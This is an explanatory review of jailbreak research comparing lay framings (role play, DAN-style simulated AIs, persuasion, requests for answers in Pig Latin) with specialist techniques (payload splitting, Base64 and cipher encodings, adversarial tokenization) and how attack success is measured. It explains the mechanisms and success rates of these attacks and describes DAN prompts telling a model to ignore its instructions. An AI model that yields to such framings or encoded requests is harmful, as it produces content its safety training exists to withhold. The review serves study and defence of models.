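# Expert and lay jailbreaks of language models: token smuggling, many-shot prompting and token-level optimisation compared with everyday framings

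## Safety training and the two ways it fails

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT have circulated on social media since OpenAI released it, and researchers have added dozens of methods. Lay users mostly change the story around a request, for instance by giving the model a character to play. Specialists also change the encoding of the request, the amount of text in front of it, or the exact characters beside it. Both groups exploit the way developers build these models in stages.

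### How a model learns to refuse

A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, before the language model receives it. From the sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so each new token depends on everything before it, including the answer so far. The choice usually involves some chance, and how much depends on a setting called temperature, so the model may refuse a request on one run and answer the same request on the next.

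*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train these models. In pretraining, they give the model truncated passages from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. The model can then continue almost any kind of text, including toxic text. Developers commonly train it next on sample answers written by paid workers, and after that on human preferences. People score or rank alternative answers, usually for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

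Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse queries about producing biological or chemical weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A refusal is a sequence of tokens that training has made likely after certain inputs, and changing the input can make it less likely.

Some developers therefore place safeguard classifiers around the model, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block harmful content. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computation by 23.7% and made the system refuse slightly more harmless questions. In the newer version, a small probe checks the model's internal activations in every conversation and passes suspicious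 exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines question and answer together. This adds about 1% to computation. All these figures are Anthropic's own. Because an attacker has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's training, testing the model alone is a poor guide to the security of the product built on it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. One of the paper's milder test prompts is a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that an attack succeeds only if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with P because the attack may have changed the wording beyond recognition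 in P′.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which hostile text reaches a model through a document or tool. In a jailbreak the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out. In an indirect prompt injection the user may be the victim, because someone else has planted instructions in a web page or email that the model retrieves for the user. The model can mistake those instructions for legitimate ones because, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, instructions and data share one context window (the limited span of tokens a model can read at once) with no enforced boundary between them.

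Some authors also count as injection any text that a user types directly to override an application's rules. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of injection attacks, therefore defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding trusted instructions. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid writing code. If a model has no system prompt (the standing instructions that an application places before the conversation), a role-play that coaxes forbidden content out of it is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. One attack can do both. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), injection puts the attacker's text into the model's context, and a jailbreak inside that text then removes the restrictions.

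### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. To illustrate both, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to reveal the endings of detective novels.

A user asks who the murderer is and tells the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The model does so because developers train models to follow harmless instructions like this one. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, since in ordinary text people who have just agreed enthusiastically to something rarely decline it in the next sentence, and the model names the murderer. In this case of competing objectives, the model's training to follow instructions and continue text outweighs its training to refuse.

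Wei and colleagues tested this mechanism on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when given a suitable opening and 6% when the opening was a plain "Hello!". In a second test, they imposed rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 complied with 25%. When they inverted the rules to encourage apologies, it complied with none. The numbers are small (22% of 32 is seven requests), but the comparison separates the effect of the instruction's content from the effect of adding extra text.

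Now suppose the user uses Morse code to ask about the murderer. The model can decode the question because its pretraining data included enough Morse code, but the refusal does not carry over because the developer's examples of questions to refuse were all in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, and demonstrated it with requests in Base64, a standard computer encoding. Under competing objectives, the training to refuse applies but another objective outweighs it, whereas here it may not apply at all.

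*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that larger models would not fix either failure. Preference training typically penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained behaviour, so the procedure itself trades safety off against other aims. A more capable model can also handle more kinds of input, all of which safety training would have to cover. Claude v1.3 showed that defending against one type of attack can leave a model open to others. It refused every role-play attack in the study, and even a harmless control request in that format, but for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

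The two failures are still hypotheses about why jailbreaks work. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' internals and described their confirmation as indirect. The categories also overlap, and the most effective attack on GPT-4 in the study combined both and succeeded on 94% of requests. Peláez-González and colleagues propose lack of robustness as a third cause. Where safety training had too few examples of some kind of harmful request, a small change in wording may be enough to stop the model from refusing. This seems to describe attacks with machine-generated strings better than either of the original two causes, since such strings need not give the model a reason to comply or hide the request from it.

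### Access and expertise

An attacker's options depend partly on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set in training, which let the attacker compute gradients that indicate how a change to the input would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the replies. Peláez-González and colleagues note that vendors generally stop users from inserting tokens into the model's side of the dialogue, whereas someone who runs the model can put any token anywhere. An attacker can also develop a prompt on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then send it to a closed model.

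"Expert" can mean someone who knows how models work, someone who does red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for a job or a bounty, or someone with weights and computing power. A person can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Wei and colleagues used their knowledge of models to derive new attacks, but they worked with black-box access to GPT-4 and Claude. They also tested prompts from jailbreakchat.com, a site where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. Whatever its inventor knew, people could copy one of these prompts, AIM, without knowing any theory. It succeeded on 75% of the requests to GPT-4, and only one other attack in the study did better on that model, although AIM failed completely on Claude v1.3.

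Professional testers use the same sources. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues took most of their techniques from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and adapted them. A bounty hunter does not need a model's weights, because a black-box attack relies only on the model's replies. Of the 34 attack methods that Xu and colleagues tabulate, six need full white-box access, and all six have public code. A person with suitable hardware and an open model can run such code without being able to explain why it works.

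### What a success rate measures

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden content. Most published studies treat several tries at one request as a single success or failure. The rate depends on who or what judges the answers, how many tries the attacker gets, and how good an answer must be to count as a success.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. It ranked first, with a score of 96.0%, when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but fell to last, with 2.7%, when another language model graded the answers for substance. Of 50 responses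 inspected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap.

Neither judge is always stricter. A trained classifier scored DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, at 0%, while the language-model judge scored it at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to settle which was right. A comparison between systems can also be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case in which two systems both yield to half of all attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it overcounts successful attacks on the first and undercounts them on the second.

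More attempts raise the success rate even if the attack gets no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, that is about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from an earlier paper, which reported 89% success for a method that varies a model's sampling settings, against 31% for a well-known search for adversarial suffixes, the machine-found strings that attackers append to a request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the second had one.

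Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in their original wording. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to the search for refusal phrases and 50% according to the language-model judge. An informal reading by hand found about 42%. A claim that an elaborate attack works better than plain asking therefore needs a plain-asking baseline with the same number of tries.

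What counts as success varies just as much. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whatever its quality. Nguyen and colleagues used a language-model judge that followed the published instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that gives a refusal zero and grades other answers from 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and for convincingness (c). The combined score, (s + c − 2)/8, has to exceed 0.5, so an answer graded 3 on both fails with exactly 0.5. Quality matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answer worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Anthropic found that some attacks cut a model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as low as 32%.

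The requests themselves also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity and judged only one a clear violation.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many different harmful requests. Developers worry about these jailbreaks most because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new technique for each request. Researchers must again choose how many requests count as "many". Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, which include chemical weapons and cyberattacks. This rule includes a technique that succeeds on 76% of requests in one area and fails in the other four, but excludes one that succeeds on 74% in all five.

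## How lay users phrase jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks that people share online are attempts at a universal jailbreak. Each is a block of text with a gap where the user pastes a request. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) call the text the exploit and the request the payload. The voting site JailbreakChat listed the templates with the most net votes first.

The exploit is usually a framing: a readable story, role or reason that makes the request seem acceptable.

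### The main framings

For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from sources such as JailbreakChat, Reddit and Discord, leaving out prompts that users had voted down. Three researchers read them and agreed on five categories. The team then combined the prompts with harmful requests and sent them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023. Human annotators graded each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response. The last column of the table gives the share of answers graded above 0.

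| Category | Prompts | Average length in words | Answers that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | 10 | 40 | 21% |
| Role play | 141 | 253 | 24% |
| Simulated AI | 218 | 359 | 27% |
| Structured response | 42 | 117 | 20% |
| Combinations | 37 | 318 | 29% |

A jailbreak counts as successful if the model doesn't decline the request, even if the answer contains no useful information. Templates that simulate an AI make up almost half of the corpus but did only slightly better than the rest. The figure for disguised intent is based on only ten prompts. GPT-4 resisted jailbreaks clearly better than the other two models.

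In disguised intent, the user claims a harmless purpose. Someone who wants the ending of a detective novel might say that she is testing how language models handle secrets, or that she only wants it for a joke. The request is still explicit, so the model's training to refuse applies, but the stated purpose also activates its training to be helpful, which makes this a case of competing objectives. The model cannot check the claim, and a developer may well want it to answer an editor who asks the same question for a good reason.

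In role play, the user asks the model to speak as a character or act out an invented situation. A retired detective who loves to spoil plots, for example, would name the murderer. A refusal would break the user's instruction and be an unlikely next line in the story. This is a case of competing objectives, because the model's training to follow instructions and its training to predict likely text both work against refusing.

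In a simulated-AI jailbreak, the user asks the model to play another AI system, or itself in a special mode without rules. These templates often forbid refusals. Yu and colleagues removed or changed parts of AIM, a template that Wei and colleagues had tested, and measured how well each version drew out misinformation. Changing the characters' names made little difference. Removing either the statements that the AI character has no ethics or the statements that it never refuses cut the share of non-refusals by almost half.

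The result fits the competing-objectives explanation, because the passages that mattered most were the ones telling the model to comply. But removing them also shortened the prompt, and longer prompts in the corpus did slightly better on ChatGPT (a correlation of about 0.21). Length probably doesn't explain the whole drop in effectiveness, since prompts with abridged versions of these passages worked better than prompts without them.

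Yu and colleagues had no category for persuasion, the use of arguments and appeals that work on people. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) treat it as one of seven jailbreak families, alongside others such as impersonation and encoding. They argue that models learn patterns of social influence from the human dialogue in their training data. A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to comply, so it mainly exploits competing objectives.

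Researchers classify the same framings differently. Yu and colleagues treat a user's plea that someone will come to harm without an answer as disguised intent, while Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme could count it as persuasion by emotion or by urgency. Giarrusso and colleagues also separate claims of special access, such as an administrator mode, from role play, whereas Yu and colleagues file them under simulated AI. Counts of how often people use each framing are therefore hard to compare between studies.

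### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known simulated AI is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced it through 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups, which they called "communities". Most were tiny and soon disappeared, but eleven had nine or more prompts.

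The earliest DAN prompts told ChatGPT to play a character that could do anything, and repeated that the character didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Some added a game in which the character lost points for refusing. A later family of prompts described a supposed developer mode and told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and make up an answer if it didn't know one. These prompts also included a line saying that the model's knowledge stopped in 2021, which would explain why it had never heard of the new mode. Prompts in the later family averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the original family. Anyone could read and edit them, but the line about the model's knowledge shows that the writer knew something about how developers train models.

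Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues infer that amateurs do most of the sharing. This is weak evidence about skill, since a specialist can post once and people can post prompts they didn't invent. Twenty-eight accounts curated jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users feared detection and asked each other not to post it publicly. These persistent users are hobbyists, but calling them lay users in the same sense as someone who copies a template would be misleading.

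To measure success, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven large families and combined them with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted. They asked each question five times. On GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one 99.8% of the time. Without a jailbreak, the questions succeeded 41.0% of the time.

The baseline is high partly because the subjects included legal opinions and political lobbying, and models answered many of these questions without a jailbreak. A jailbreak could even cause a refusal. One template gave the model a character whose only purpose was sexual, and the character declined to write campaign emails because they fell outside that purpose.

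These success rates are far higher than those Yu and colleagues found, even though Shen and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an answer only if it addressed the question. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. Shen and colleagues took theirs from families that had spread widely, and users tend to share prompts that work. Yu and colleagues averaged over their whole corpus and three models. The two studies also used different questions.

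After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. This protection was sensitive to wording. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, which a lay user could do by substituting synonyms, raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

Piet and colleagues trained a classifier to detect jailbreaks, using one month of examples from 2023, and tested it on later ones. It missed 0.2% at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own labels was enough to keep up with new jailbreaks, which suggests that the shared templates changed gradually.

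### Persuasion as a method

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng and colleagues point out that people persuade each other without any training, and that even two-year-olds can influence their families to some extent. Users may therefore persuade a model to drop a refusal without thinking of it as a jailbreak. Zeng and colleagues made this everyday skill systematic by listing 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences and building a model that rewrites plain requests in bulk, using one technique for each rewrite. For the detective novel, an appeal to authority might cite a librarian who recommends that readers learn the ending first.

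*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises the findings that jailbreaks were substantially more successful with appeals to emotion, authority and logic, and that stronger models could be more susceptible than weaker ones. The second finding agrees with Wei and colleagues' argument that larger models would not fix the failures of safety training. Both findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, and persuasion may be more or less effective against 2026 models.

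Later researchers have automated the method further. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) reworded 520 harmful requests using the five techniques that had worked best. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) used an uncensored model to rewrite each request once for each psychological principle.

Rewriting a request persuasively makes it harder to tell why a jailbreak worked. The new version adds an argument for complying, but it also changes the wording, and the new wording alone may be enough if Peláez-González and colleagues are right about lack of robustness. A fair test of persuasion would compare the persuasive version with a neutral paraphrase of the same length.

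The method is also hard to classify as either expert or lay. A lay user could have written any one of these prompts, but it takes some expertise to build a system that writes thousands of them and keeps the ones that work.

### Novices and self-rated experts

Yu and colleagues also watched 92 people write jailbreaks. All of them had used ChatGPT, and they rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or less counted as novices, and the 46 who chose 6 or more as experts. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5 to help create a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked.

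Of the 46 novices, 39 simply asked for what they wanted, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and the model refused every time. Then 21 novices made small changes to the request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too.

The experts knew the popular templates and mostly imitated them, even copying names such as DAN. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts, or 95.3%, did so, but 41 of the 46 experts is 89.1% (95.3% would match 41 of 43). The count is probably more reliable than the percentage.

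Novices who moved beyond the plain request arrived at similar strategies on their own, with more varied wording. Some presented the fake story as a way to protect people, such as by helping readers recognise false reports. Yu and colleagues had not seen this pattern in their corpus. Every participant who tried it got at least one detailed answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that novices were more inventive because existing prompts had influenced them less. The experts may also have had less need to invent anything, since the prompts they already knew worked.

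Experts more often obtained answers graded 2 or 3, whereas some novices never got past a refusal. Experts also had higher total scores, but these totals add up the grades of all attempts, so they reflect persistence as well as skill.

Half of each group could use ChatGPT as an assistant, but this made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores. Nine people asked it to write an entire jailbreak, and it refused. Asking for part of one, such as a list of excuses or an imaginary setting, worked better.

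Yu and colleagues then had a language model revise 766 of the participants' failed prompts for up to 100 rounds, and 729 produced a fake news story. The 37 that still failed were short, plain requests like those most novices had started with. A limit of 100 rounds is generous, because repetition alone can greatly raise a success rate.

The study has several limits. Participants rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or more, so it effectively compares beginners with people who knew the popular templates. It included few specialists who break models for a living. It tested only one mild task on one model, GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

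The task also left out a difficulty that a lay attacker would face. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) argues that a non-expert has to pick a working jailbreak from the many that exist, then ask a question that draws out usable detail. Almost anyone can tell whether a fake news story is believable, but someone who knows no chemistry is less able to ask a precise chemistry question or notice a wrong answer.

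*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that 89.6% of novices with access to language models did not indicate any difficulty overcoming the safeguards. This may not reflect skill at jailbreaking, because participants whose questions the models never refused would have had no difficulty to report.

### Jailbreaks in real conversations

Shared templates are a biased sample of what people type, because users have little reason to post failed attempts. Conversation logs include the failures. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) extracted 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat, a collection of 4.8 million conversations from people who agreed to the publication of their logs in return for free access to ChatGPT models. About 43.5% of the requests had sexual, fetish or body-humour content, and the models refused about 23%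 of these, compared with 1.9% of the others.

To see how users revised their requests, Deshmukh and colleagues linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one, producing trees of related versions. They used a language model to identify the prompts that contained a jailbreak. In 83.1% of cases, the first jailbreak in a tree was also its first prompt. They conclude that users typically jailbreak from the start rather than in reaction to a refusal.

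This may not contradict Yu and colleagues, whose novices mostly began with the plain request, because the method could easily miss such a beginning. Deshmukh and colleagues excluded prompts of fewer than 20 words, and the plain request for a fake news story has ten. They also linked only prompts with similar text. If a user makes a short request and then puts a template of several hundred words in front of it, the two versions share little text, so the second starts a new tree. Some of the 83.1% may therefore be people who had already asked plainly and been refused.

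The logs also show users getting around refusals by sending the same prompt again, which takes no expertise or framing. Among sensitive requests, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the same text, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. For the average user, these repeats avoided refusal about 36% of the time. Among users who tried both, repeating the request worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one, probably because a refusal already in the context makes another more likely.

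Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations, including some from hacking events, to test whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversation. They compared measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability in a sample of about 104,000 conversations. Nearly all of the differences were negligible. The largest was in length, but the user's messages in a randomly chosen jailbreak are longer than those in a randomly chosen normal conversation only about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are stuck at a certain level of sophistication.

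Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended. This would include a user and a model swearing at each other but exclude a polite request framed as research. The study therefore shows that toxic conversations are not especially complex, a less surprising result. Shen and colleagues counted only prompts that users had labelled as jailbreaks, and found them one and a half times as long as other shared prompts.

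It is also unclear how many of the people in these logs are lay users. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that WildChat attracted people who were good with technology, or who wanted anonymity for prompts that break the rules, and they see no way to measure this bias. Users' motives vary too. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is a test set of 609 prompts built from conversations that members of a Korean forum posted themselves. These users were playing with a social chatbot and testing its limits. Some users of such chatbots try to "tame" them or start sexual conversations with them.

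### A lay user who asks for Pig Latin

A user with no technical knowledge can ask in plain English who the murderer is and request the answer in Pig Latin. This children's game moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "butler" becomes "utlerbay". The answer looks harmless, but the user can translate it back. Yu and colleagues found such requests among the prompts that hobbyists share and classified them as "structured response".

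Asking for an answer in Pig Latin could exploit either of two failures of safety training, mismatched generalisation or competing objectives. An encoded question would rely on mismatched generalisation, but here the question is in ordinary English and only the answer has an unusual form. Mismatched generalisation could still explain the failure, because the developer may have given the model few examples of refusing in Pig Latin. The instruction also rules out the usual English wording of a refusal, much as Wei and colleagues' rules did when they tested competing objectives. Comparing Pig Latin with an equally restrictive instruction in normal English could separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues report results only for structured response as a whole, their least successful category, which also includes prompts that supply the beginning of the answer or hide the request in a computer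 program.

Asking for Pig Latin changes the encoding but gives the model no story, role or reason, so it is not a framing. Changing the encoding is supposed to be the specialist's approach, yet a child could think of Pig Latin. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists camouflaging words among the techniques that non-experts use, along with fictional characters and stories that escalate over several turns. The type of technique is thus an unreliable sign of the user's expertise. A lay user can ask for a simple code without knowing what a token is, though that knowledge helps someone who wants to choose exactly where a sensitive word is split.

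## Token smuggling and encoded requests

A user who knows that models read tokens can try to change the tokens that represent a sensitive word. "Token smuggling" can refer to three ways of doing this. In 2023 it meant splitting a word into pieces and getting the model to rejoin them. Some writers also use it for encoding a whole request, for example in Base64, a cipher or a rare script. In a newer method, adversarial tokenization, the attacker leaves every letter unchanged but splits the text into different tokens.

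Anyone can type a split word or paste an encoded sentence into a chat window, but adversarial tokenization requires direct control over the tokens, which chat services don't normally give users.

### Where the name comes from

Pirate Wires (2023) described a "token smuggling" jailbreak for GPT-4 on 18 March 2023, four days after OpenAI announced the model. The article credited the jailbreak to The Prompt Report, a newsletter written, according to Fortune (2023), by Alex Albert, the creator of the voting site JailbreakChat. The name may be slightly older. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper about a prompt-hacking competition, attributes the name to a Reddit user called Nin_kat, whose 2023 post has a title about smuggling tokens.

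*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, a February 2023 paper by Kang and colleagues, calls token smuggling "payload splitting", and Wei and colleagues treat the two names as equivalent. The tutorial site Learn Prompting uses "token smuggling" more loosely, for almost any disguise of a word, including a deliberate typo. Hobbyists and academics described much the same technique at about the same time, so it's hard to say which group should get credit for it.

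### How a split word gets through

Suppose the developer in the detective-novel example also blocks every message containing the word "murderer". A user writes that *a* stands for "mur" and *b* for "derer", and asks who the *a* + *b* is.

The filter searches the message for the forbidden word, finds no match because the eight letters never appear in a row, and passes the message on. The tokenizer then turns the two pieces into tokens that differ from the usual ones for "murderer". The model can still work out the word, because its pretraining data included computer code and puzzles that join pieces of text. But the developer's examples of questions to refuse probably contained few words split into pieces, so the model may not refuse this one, a failure known as mismatched generalisation.

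The filter and the safety training fail for different reasons, and one can fail without the other. A model may well recognise and refuse the reassembled question even though the filter let it through.

In the version that Pirate Wires described, timing also matters because the model doesn't piece the word together until it has started its output. A refusal is less likely at that point because it would have to interrupt the answer. Splitting can therefore exploit competing objectives as well. The early examples also combined splitting with framing. In one that *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* reproduces, the user asks ChatGPT to imagine another model with no special filtering, so the example's success doesn't show what splitting achieves by itself.

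Wei and colleagues tested an automated version on their 32 harmful requests. They asked GPT-4 which words in each request a content filter should flag, and then split those words. In the request about cutting down a stop sign, GPT-4 picked out "cut down" and "stop sign". The attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude v1.3. The user doesn't need to know which words are likely to trigger a refusal, because a model can find them.

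### Requests in Base64 and other codes

Base64 represents computer data with 64 common characters, turning every three bytes into four characters, so "cat" becomes "Y2F0". Anyone who recognises it can decode it, and free websites convert text in either direction.

The other codes in Wei and colleagues' study were just as simple. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, as in "butl3r". ROT13 shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which turns "butler" into "ohgyre". The table gives the share of the 32 requests that drew a harmful, on-topic answer.

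| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 3% |

These figures don't support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked for three requests (9%) and encoding only the answer worked for two (6%). On Claude, encoding only the request worked for none and encoding only the answer worked for one. The advantage of encoding both over encoding either alone is much clearer.

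As with Pig Latin, asking for an encoded answer may exploit competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues also think a partial answer in readable English steers the model back towards refusing.

Base64 succeeded even more often when combined with an instruction to begin the answer in a certain way and a ban on the usual wording of a refusal. This combination worked on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% of requests to Claude. Both added instructions are in plain English, and users had already put similar ones in the templates they shared.

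Wei and colleagues also had each model generate its own way to disguise a request. Claude produced Base64 again, and sometimes replaced letters with similar-looking ones from the Cherokee script, while GPT-4 produced leetspeak in Spanish. This method succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4 and 12% of those to Claude. These rates are lower than for Base64 alone, but the user doesn't need to know any codes.

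### The model must be able to read the code

An encoded request only works if the model can decode it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, mostly couldn't read Base64. It gave a harmful answer to 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. It also failed an encoded control question whose harmless answer was "a unicorn". The role-play template AIM succeeded on 97% of requests, so the model's inability to read Base64, not especially strong refusal training, protected it from the encoded requests.

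GPT-4's difficulty reading the ROT13 cipher also protected it against requests encoded that way, and 62% of its responses to them were unclear. Wei and colleagues warned that later models might learn to read the cipher.

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encoded 50 harmful requests using well-known codes and a cipher of their own that replaces words with other words, for which they gave the model a key. They recorded how often each model fully decoded the request and, separately, how often another model judged its response unsafe.

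| Code | GPT-4o: decoded | GPT-4o: unsafe | Gemini 1.5 Flash: decoded | Gemini 1.5 Flash: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Leetspeak | 92% | 24% | 92% | 48% |
| Words spelled backwards | 94% | 40% | 8% | 66% |
| Word substitution | 98% | 40% | 92% | 66% |

Wei and colleagues had warned that later models might be able to read ROT13, and GPT-4o could. It also decoded every Base64 request but gave an unsafe response to only 10%. Handa and colleagues think developers had added common codes to safety training by then. This is plausible, though they couldn't inspect the training data. GPT-4o refused requests less often when they used a code its developers were unlikely to have covered.

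A model can give an unsafe response to an encoded request without fully decoding it. Gemini 1.5 Flash fully decoded only 8% of the requests with words spelled backwards but gave unsafe responses to 66%. Handa and colleagues found that models often reconstruct part of a sentence and infer the rest. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded far less when the original text was random characters than when it was harmless sentences. This suggests that the models partly guess at a likely sentence, and a good guess may be enough for a jailbreak.

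The study's highest success rates should be compared with the results for unencoded requests. Handa and colleagues added a sentence to each request that nudged the model towards an unsafe answer. With this sentence and no encoding, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave unsafe responses to 66% of requests. Word substitution raised this to 88%. On GPT-4o, the sentence alone produced no unsafe responses, and word substitution raised the rate to 40%, a much larger gain.

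Handa and colleagues then applied one cipher on top of another. GPT-4o was the only one of the four models that could read the result. It was also the most exposed, with the highest attack success rate against it rising from 40% to 78%. These results are for models from 2024. They count unsafe responses without measuring whether they were useful, and a model that has to work through a cipher may give a worse answer.

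### Cutting the same text differently

In all of these attacks, the text itself changes. Adversarial tokenization changes only the cuts between tokens.

The word "cat" has two gaps between its letters, and each can be cut or left uncut, which gives four splits: cat, c|at, ca|t and c|a|t. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps and so at most 2^(n − 1) splits, which is 32 for "butler". For a request of 60 characters, the limit is 2^59, or about 576 quadrillion. The real number is smaller, because every piece has to be in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with length.

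A tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way every time. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts with single characters and merges pairs that were common in the tokenizer's training data. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". It could also split the word into "peng" and "uin", but the model would rarely receive that version.

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) first tested whether text keeps its meaning for a model when it is split into tokens in unusual ways. They gave three small open models 15 multiple-choice questions, with 128 random splits at each distance from the standard one. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the standard, so a slightly unusual split preserved most of the meaning.

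They then tried random ways of splitting one harmful request into tokens. The standard split tended to produce the least useful answers, as scored by StrongREJECT. On Llama 3, scores rose as the splits became more unusual and then fell, perhaps because the model began to misread the request. On OLMo 2, which interpreted unusual splits more reliably, scores tended to keep rising.

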